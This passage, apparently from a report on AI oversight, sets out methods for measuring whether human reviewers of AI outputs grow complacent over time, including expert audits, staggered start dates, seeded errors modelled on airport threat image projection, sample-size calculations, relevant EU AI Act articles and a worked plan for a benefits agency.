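Facebook's moderators received accuracy scores based on comparing their verdicts with another person's, so a score could stay high while both people overlooked more violations. An evaluation of routine oversight has to avoid that problem and separate the effect of time from the effects of staff turnover, software updates and the end of special attention. No single design does all of this, so evaluators need to combine several.

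### Scoring against true errors

To measure accuracy instead of agreement, an evaluator draws a random sample of the system's outputs, both approved and rejected. Two experts from outside the team judge each output separately, without seeing the reviewers' verdicts, and a third settles any disagreement. Comparing the reviewers' decisions with the experts' answers gives both components of oversight quality.

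Outside experts are less likely to share the reviewers' habits, but their own standards can shift. Evaluators can check for this by mixing some old outputs into each new batch and seeing whether the experts still give the same answers. Standards can also shift when the scorer changes. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes a 2010 dip in the share of airport security officers who passed their annual skills tests on the first attempt. The Transportation Security Administration, which employs the officers, said its own staff had taken over the scoring from a contractor and were less flexible.

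The main drawback is the amount of expert time required. Detecting a large decline takes roughly 135 errors, and if 2% of outputs are wrong, experts have to examine about 6,750 outputs to find that many. If two experts each spend three minutes on every output, each measurement takes 675 hours of their combined time.

### Following reviewers past the pilot

Before launch, the organisation should write down when it will measure oversight again, what it will measure and how large a fall would matter. It then has to keep to those dates even if the early results are excellent, so that nobody ends the evaluation while the numbers look good. The hospital records suggest following up for around two years, since responses to the depression alert in Los Angeles held steady for about 21 months before they declined.

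A long follow-up can show whether oversight changed without showing why. The team's average can fall because good reviewers left, so evaluators should report results separately for people who were there throughout. The AI system can also change, sometimes without notice. Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 experts for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), all of whom had run or were running studies of how AI affects people's performance. One had noticed that a model refused more requests after an update, although it was nominally the same model. An organisation can detect such changes by saving a batch of inputs at launch and running it through the current system at each follow-up.

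The proposed measure of alert fatigue is a sustained fall in appropriate responses from a baseline. Detecting such a fall also requires follow-up over time, and it is just as hard to tell what caused it.

#### Staggered start dates

Random start dates can separate the effects of experience from those of calendar time. Suppose an organisation randomly divides its reviewers into three groups, which start using the tool in months 1, 5 and 9. In month 9, the first group has eight months of experience and the third has none, but both are using the same software in the same season. If the first group catches fewer errors, experience with the tool is the likely reason. Comparing the groups' results in their first month of use shows how much calendar time affected performance.

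Many organisations introduce new tools in phases, and one of the experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed regards these roll-outs as an underused and inexpensive source of evidence. Comparing reviewers who get a tool early with those who get it later can mislead, because keen reviewers may ask to go first. Drawing lots for the order would avoid this problem at little extra cost.

Staggering the groups doesn't stop people in different groups from talking. If the first group tells the third that nobody checks the routine cases, the third may start with habits that the first took eight months to acquire. The groups will then look alike, and the evaluator may wrongly conclude that experience makes no difference. Assigning whole offices instead of individuals reduces this problem, but a trial with only a few offices in each group gives much less precise results. Later groups may also get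 better training, because the trainers have had practice.

#### New and experienced reviewers on the same cases

An organisation that has already introduced its tool everywhere can still compare reviewers who started last month with those who started a year ago. It can place identical cases in both groups' ordinary queues in the same week and compare their decisions. Any difference between the groups then can't be due to case difficulty or a software update.

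But the people who stayed for a year may differ from those who left, and they know more about the job as well as the tool. A benefits officer with ten years' experience might catch more errors than a new recruit even if the officer has become complacent. Comparing people with similar job experience helps, although it can't replace random start dates. The cases should also arrive unannounced as part of ordinary work, because experienced reviewers might check much better in a special test session than they usually do.

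### Withdrawing support at random

When Uber removed the second operator from its test cars, the remaining operators were also growing more familiar with the job, so investigators couldn't separate the effects of the two changes. An organisation could separate them by removing support from some teams before others.

Suppose a pilot provides a help desk and half an hour of protected checking time each day. When the pilot ends, the organisation draws lots to decide which teams lose the protected time immediately and which keep it for two more months. Both groups have had the tool for the same length of time, so a difference between them should come from losing the protected time. Withdrawing the help desk separately would show whether it mattered too.

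Teams will know what support they have lost, and some may check less out of annoyance. The organisation also needs to set a minimum standard and restore the support if checking falls below it, since it would be hard to justify letting errors reach the public for the sake of a clean comparison.

The same method works for study staff. Observers can leave some offices early while evaluators keep measuring oversight in every office through planted errors or a later audit. Evaluators can't use the observers' own records for this, because those records stop when the observers leave.

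### Measuring without warning

Unannounced checks reduce the observation effect, but only if they stay secret. TSA covertly tests its officers by sending people through checkpoints with prohibited items. For years, in one of its main testing programmes, staff at each airport ran the tests locally. In 2015 TSA hired a contractor to repeat the tests at 40 airports, and GAO reported that officers did worse than in the local tests. TSA concluded that the earlier pass rates had probably been too high.

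Initial results supported the agency's suspicion that officers had known about some of the tests. Officials at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted said it was hard to find testers nobody would recognise. A smaller airport used new hires, members of the National Guard and staff from other federal agencies. The gap between local and contractor results narrowed over the next six months of contractor testing, and TSA attributed this to better communication with the people running the local tests.

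A hospital or software company would probably have the same difficulty, since reviewers often know who audits them. An outside evaluator can choose the timing and the cases without telling local managers. Reviewers will still know that someone might be checking. If the organisation plans to keep making unannounced checks indefinitely, that awareness is part of routine use and doesn't bias the result.

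### Seeded test cases at airports

A seeded test case is a known error placed among real or realistic work. Because the evaluator knows where the error is, nobody has to search thousands of outputs for rare mistakes.

Airports have used threat image projection for decades to measure how well screeners detect threats during routine work. The X-ray machine inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the machine immediately shows whether the item was fake. If it was, the screener has to examine the bag again without it. If the screener doesn't respond in time, the machine displays a message that they missed a projected image, as Hofer and Schwaninger explain in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*.

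In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these fake threats, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The target was to show one in 2.9% of bags. To see whether screeners' scores on the fake threats predicted how well they detected real objects, the researchers compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests. Screeners whose score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the item in a covert test.

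The scores were better at ranking screeners than at estimating how many real threats they would find. Screeners found 79% of the items in covert tests, a smaller share than they found of the fake images. They also detected a larger share of the fakes over the four years, and the researchers couldn't tell whether they had become more skilled or had learned to recognize the images. The system gave no usable false alarm rate, because screeners stop many bags for legitimate reasons such as oversized liquids.

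#### Whether seeding raises vigilance

Seeding makes targets less rare. In the letter-search experiments by Becker and colleagues, adding displays that contained targets raised detection on the ordinary displays. In a later experiment, participants looked for two kinds of letter, one of which made up 80% of the added targets. Detection of that letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while detection of the other barely changed, from 66.9% to 69.9%. The benefit appeared even without feedback, so it probably came mostly from participants believing that the frequently added letter was common.

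Evidence from airports supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted threat image projection compared with those that hadn't, but the airports that adopted it may differ in other ways. TSA told GAO in 2017 that it considered the system an effective vigilance tool, although it didn't find the results useful for designing training.

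If seeding does raise vigilance, it also distorts the measurement. In the signal detection example from the theory section, overseer A's catch rate falls from 80% to 51% when the system's error rate drops from 2% to 0.2%. Seeding errors into 1% of cases would raise the total error rate to about 1.2%. If A adjusted optimally to that rate, the catch rate would be about 74%, and the wrongful rejection rate would rise from 0.25% to about 1.6%. If an organisation seeded cases during its pilot and then stopped, its catch rate would fall from the 74% it had measured to 51%.

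An organization can measure oversight by planting known errors and counting how many reviewers catch, but this can lead reviewers to expect more errors than usual, so the result may not reflect routine use. The organization can avoid this by planting errors for as long as the oversight is in use, as airports do with fake threat images in baggage scans. Otherwise, it should plant them too rarely to change what reviewers expect, which means waiting longer for a result.

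#### Realism and learning to spot the seeds

Reviewers who recognise a test case may catch it without being able to catch a real error. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 fake threat images. After adjusting for how they had chosen the images, the researchers found that 34% looked artificial or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. This was true of 65% of images with the threat projected onto loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with a bag or suitcase. An automated tool that inserts errors into AI-written text would probably produce some equally odd combinations.

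Preparing a complete test case by hand allows someone to check it before it is planted. Organisations should also plant some realistic cases without errors. If every test case contains an error, a reviewer who realises that a case is a test knows to reject it. Making half of the test cases correct prevents this, and also lets organisations measure how often reviewers reject correct cases.

After a test period, evaluators can ask reviewers to pick out the planted cases from a mixed set. If the reviewers do much better than chance, the catch rate is suspect. No reviewer should see the same planted case twice, and the organisation needs to keep adding new ones.

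Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average detection rate approaches 90%, because scores that high no longer distinguish good screeners from excellent ones. But making the set harder lowers the average even if nobody has become less careful. To measure a trend, evaluators should set aside some cases of known difficulty and show different ones in each period.

Seeds can also mislead reviewers. Buser and colleagues warn that baggage screeners who encounter threats only as fakes may wrongly assume a bag is safe once the machine reports that it contains no fake. Seeds may also direct attention to the kinds of error the evaluator thought of, so a random audit of real outputs is still necessary to find other kinds.

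#### Safe removal and consent

A planted dosing error in a message to a patient could hurt someone, unlike a fake gun in an X-ray image. The safest seeds are entirely fictional cases, or changes that affect only what the reviewer sees, as in Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers. If a seed has to go into real work, the system should block its release whatever the reviewer decides, and an independent check should confirm the block. The organisation should test the block and the check before planting anything.

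Screeners at the airport in Buser's study knew that the machines were monitoring their performance. Reviewers elsewhere can agree in advance to have fake cases mixed into their work, without being told which ones are fake. They will reasonably want to know whether they could lose their jobs because of the results. Airports in the EU must give extra training to screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports also reward or penalise screeners according to their scores.

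Scoring individual reviewers reliably takes a lot of data. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 fake images per screener were enough to roughly separate stronger from weaker performers while average detection was below 90%. For decisions with consequences for an individual screener, it took between 159 and 324 images, depending on the half-year, to meet a common minimum standard of reliability. A reviewer who sees five seeds a month would take 20 months to reach even 100. Most organisations should therefore use seeds to judge the arrangement as a whole and promise not to discipline anyone over them, which also gives reviewers less reason to hunt for seeds.

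The seeding programme can decay after a promising start. GAO found that nearly 14% of American airports reported no threat image results in the 2013 financial year. At some airports, TSA had switched the function off for long periods because the software didn't work with new X-ray machines. At others, old machines couldn't upload results automatically and staff hadn't sent them in by hand.

### How many seeded cases an evaluation needs

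Suppose an organisation wants to detect a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 65%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The usual formula gives the number of seeded cases for each period:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.65 × 0.35) ÷ (0.80 − 0.65)² ≈ 135

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. If 1% of cases are seeded, reviewers have to work through 13,500 cases in each period. Smaller falls require far more:

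| Fall in catch rate | Seeded cases per period | All cases per period, if 1% are seeded |
|---|---|---|
| 80% to 50% | 36 | 3,600 |
| 80% to 65% | 135 | 13,500 |
| 80% to 70% | 290 | 29,000 |
| 80% to 75% | 1,090 | 109,000 |

A team that reviews 500 cases a day would need 27 working days to measure the 15-point fall, while a team that reviews 100 would need more than six months. A small team can seed errors into a larger share of its cases, but its reviewers will then encounter errors much more often than usual.

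The formula assumes that every result is independent. In practice, a careful reviewer catches most of their seeds and a careless one misses most of theirs, so 15 seeds shown to one person are less informative than 15 shown to different people. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the sample by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *m* is the number of seeds per reviewer and *ρ* measures how alike one reviewer's results are. With 15 seeds each and a *ρ* of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.7. The evaluation then needs about 230 seeded cases per period, or 23,000 cases in total. Testing the same people in both periods recovers some of this loss, because steady differences between reviewers cancel out.

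### Testing over several sessions before launch

Microsoft researchers developed a way to look for changes in behaviour before a tool reaches its users (*HINT*; Chen, Schnabel and colleagues, 2022). They hired people online to complete an email task in six sessions. People worked without AI in the first two sessions, which measured their starting ability, and with AI in the next four. The researchers could keep the AI's quality constant or change it halfway through. They recorded accuracy, effort and how often people accepted the AI's suggestions, and asked people how much they trusted it.

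One study recruited 400 people for eight versions of its test and analysed data from 313. In one task, an AI flagged emails that mentioned events. People noticed when the AI's quality dropped, but they hardly responded when a poor version improved. One participant explained that the AI was wrong so often that they had started ignoring it. A pilot with a weak early version could therefore lead reviewers to dismiss a much better one later.

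The sessions without AI also showed that two groups using different versions of the AI had differed in ability before either saw it. Without those sessions, the researchers could have mistaken that difference for an effect of the AI.

The whole HINT test probably took around 40 minutes or less, since participants could earn at most about $8 at an average of $12 an hour or more. It can therefore show how people respond to a few sessions of good or bad performance, but not to a year of it. The researchers also excluded people who quit, found nothing or marked implausible numbers of emails. This makes the data cleaner, but may remove the careless reviewers whom a study of oversight needs to include. Nine of 13 practitioners who saw the results said they would use the method. An organisation could adapt it to oversight by planting errors in the last session and comparing the detection rate with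 that of an earlier session.

Researchers proposed a more direct test of complacency in May 2026, but have not yet published results. They plan to have 200 people check an AI system's verdicts on possible phishing emails (messages that try to trick the reader into revealing information), and to test how well people detect a wrong verdict after a streak of correct ones. The streaks may need to be long, because students in the life-support simulation detected a wrong diagnosis about as well after 20 correct ones as after 5.

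An organisation with a seeding programme can run a similar test at work for almost no cost. If software plants errors at random in 1% of cases, the average gap between them is 100 cases, but about one gap in 20 is longer than 300. Comparing catch rates after short and long gaps would show whether reviewers become less alert when they haven't recently met a planted error. Noticing a real error would also end a gap, so the evaluator should count from the last error of either kind.

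### What the EU AI Act would reveal

The EU AI Act regulates human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including those public authorities use to decide who receives benefits. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, stay aware of the risk of automation bias, and override or stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

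The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act from 27 July 2026. An independent guide to the amendments, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, lists no changes to Article 14, but the high-risk rules will now apply later, from 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits decisions and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendments also weakened a separate duty on training. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff understood AI well enough, but now have to take measures to support that understanding. An inspector can therefore ask what training took place, but the duty no longer depends on how much staff learned.

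Article 60 of the EU AI Act limits tests in real-world conditions to a year, including any extension. A year-long test would have ended before the decline in Los Angeles began, and at about the time overrides started to rise in Seoul. The Act now also has an Article 60a, which covers such tests for products under separate safety laws, such as vehicles and aircraft.

The rules on monitoring after release come closer to what is needed. Article 72 requires providers to collect data on a system's performance throughout its life and evaluate whether it still complies with the Act, including Article 14. But Article 14 mainly concerns what the design allows overseers to do, so if reviewers stop reading but the "reject" button still works, a provider could plausibly argue that the system complies.

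Article 26 also requires the organisations using these systems to monitor their operation and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The logs may not show which approved outputs were wrong, and an organisation that deletes them after six months can't use them to compare oversight in the second year with oversight at launch. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, which would expose some missed errors after harm had occurred. None of these provisions explicitly requires anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch, so oversight could get much worse without anyone recording the decline. A provider could include seeded tests in its monitoring plan under Article 72, and a regulator could encourage this.

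### A plan for a benefits agency

A hypothetical regional agency uses an AI system to read applications for housing benefit and draft decisions. Sixty caseworkers check the drafts and can approve, correct or reject them. Each caseworker checks 25 drafts a day, spends 18 minutes on each, and works 20 days a month. The AI makes a mistake in about 2% of drafts, such as overlooking a child or misreading someone's income. The agency wants caseworkers to catch at least 80% of these mistakes.

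Gaube and colleagues distinguish people who check individual outputs from a "systemic" layer of oversight that looks at performance over a longer period. The agency gives this second job to a small unit outside the caseworkers' chain of command, which proceeds as follows:

1. Before launch, the unit publishes its measures, its follow-up dates over two years and its rule for responding to a decline. It agrees with staff that it will use test results only for groups.
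2. It writes 200 fictional applications with a flawed draft and 200 with a correct one. Two separate blocks stop the agency from paying these claims or sending letters about them.
3. It draws lots to decide which 20 caseworkers start in month 1, which 20 in month 5 and which 20 in month 9.
4. Software places the fictional claims at random in the ordinary queues, permanently. Flawed ones make up 1% of each caseworker's drafts and correct ones another 1%. Nobody sees the same claim twice.
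5. In months 9 and 10, the unit compares the first group with the third on the same set of fictional claims. Each group receives about 200 flawed ones, just above the 196 needed to detect a fall from 80% to 65% with ten per caseworker and a *ρ* of 0.05.
6. In month 13, a random half of each group loses the help desk and protected checking time that came with the launch. The other half keeps them until month 15.
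7. Every six months, outside experts examine 1,000 real drafts without seeing the caseworkers' decisions. This audit estimates the AI's current error rate and looks for mistakes that the fictional claims don't cover.

In the first year, caseworkers would spend about 1,440 hours on 4,800 fictional claims. Writing the claims would take perhaps 400 hours, and two audits another 600. The total is about 2,440 hours, or a little over 3% of the time caseworkers spend reviewing drafts that year. The agency could then detect a fall to 65%, which at full scale would let through an extra 90 wrong decisions a month.

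Managers may object that 20 caseworkers have to wait eight months for a tool that could save time. The agency could shorten the intervals, but the groups would then differ less in experience and a slow decline would be harder to see. Applicants' representatives may object that fictional claims delay real ones. Once everyone has started using the tool, the fictional claims take up the time of 1.2 full-time caseworkers, and the agency should hire to cover it. Caseworkers may feel that their employer is trying to trick them, and the promise not to use individual results will only help if managers keep it. Fictional claims may also keep caseworkers more alert than usual, which is one reason they continue indefinitely under the plan.

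The rule for acting on a decline takes effect in month 9, when all 60 caseworkers have started and the agency receives about 300 results on flawed claims each month. If caseworkers catch fewer than 72% of the flawed claims in any month, a second caseworker immediately begins checking the types of claim where a mistake would do the most harm. A true catch rate of 80% would trigger the rule by chance in fewer than one month in 1,000, while a true rate of 65% would trigger it in about 99% of months.

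The unit then looks for the cause. If all three groups got worse on the same date, it checks for a software update, a new benefits rule or a heavier caseload. If each group got worse after a similar number of months, familiarity is a more likely cause, and the unit shows caseworkers examples of errors they missed. If only those without protected time got worse, the agency restores that time.

The unit also brings forward its next audit, because caseworkers may have had good reason to check less. At launch, 2% of drafts were wrong and caseworkers caught 80% of the mistakes, so about 4 wrong decisions per 1,000 got through. If the AI's error rate had since fallen to 1%, a catch rate of 65% would let through 3.5 per 1,000. The agency could then accept the lower catch rate, as long as caseworkers were still catching the most harmful mistakes. But an audit that finds 10 errors in 1,000 drafts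 is compatible with a true error rate of up to 1.8%, so the unit should examine several thousand more drafts before it relaxes the standard.

If the lower rate isn't justified and caseworkers are still catching fewer than 72% of flawed claims two months later, the agency stops using AI drafts for the affected types of claim. Caseworkers go back to deciding those from the application itself.
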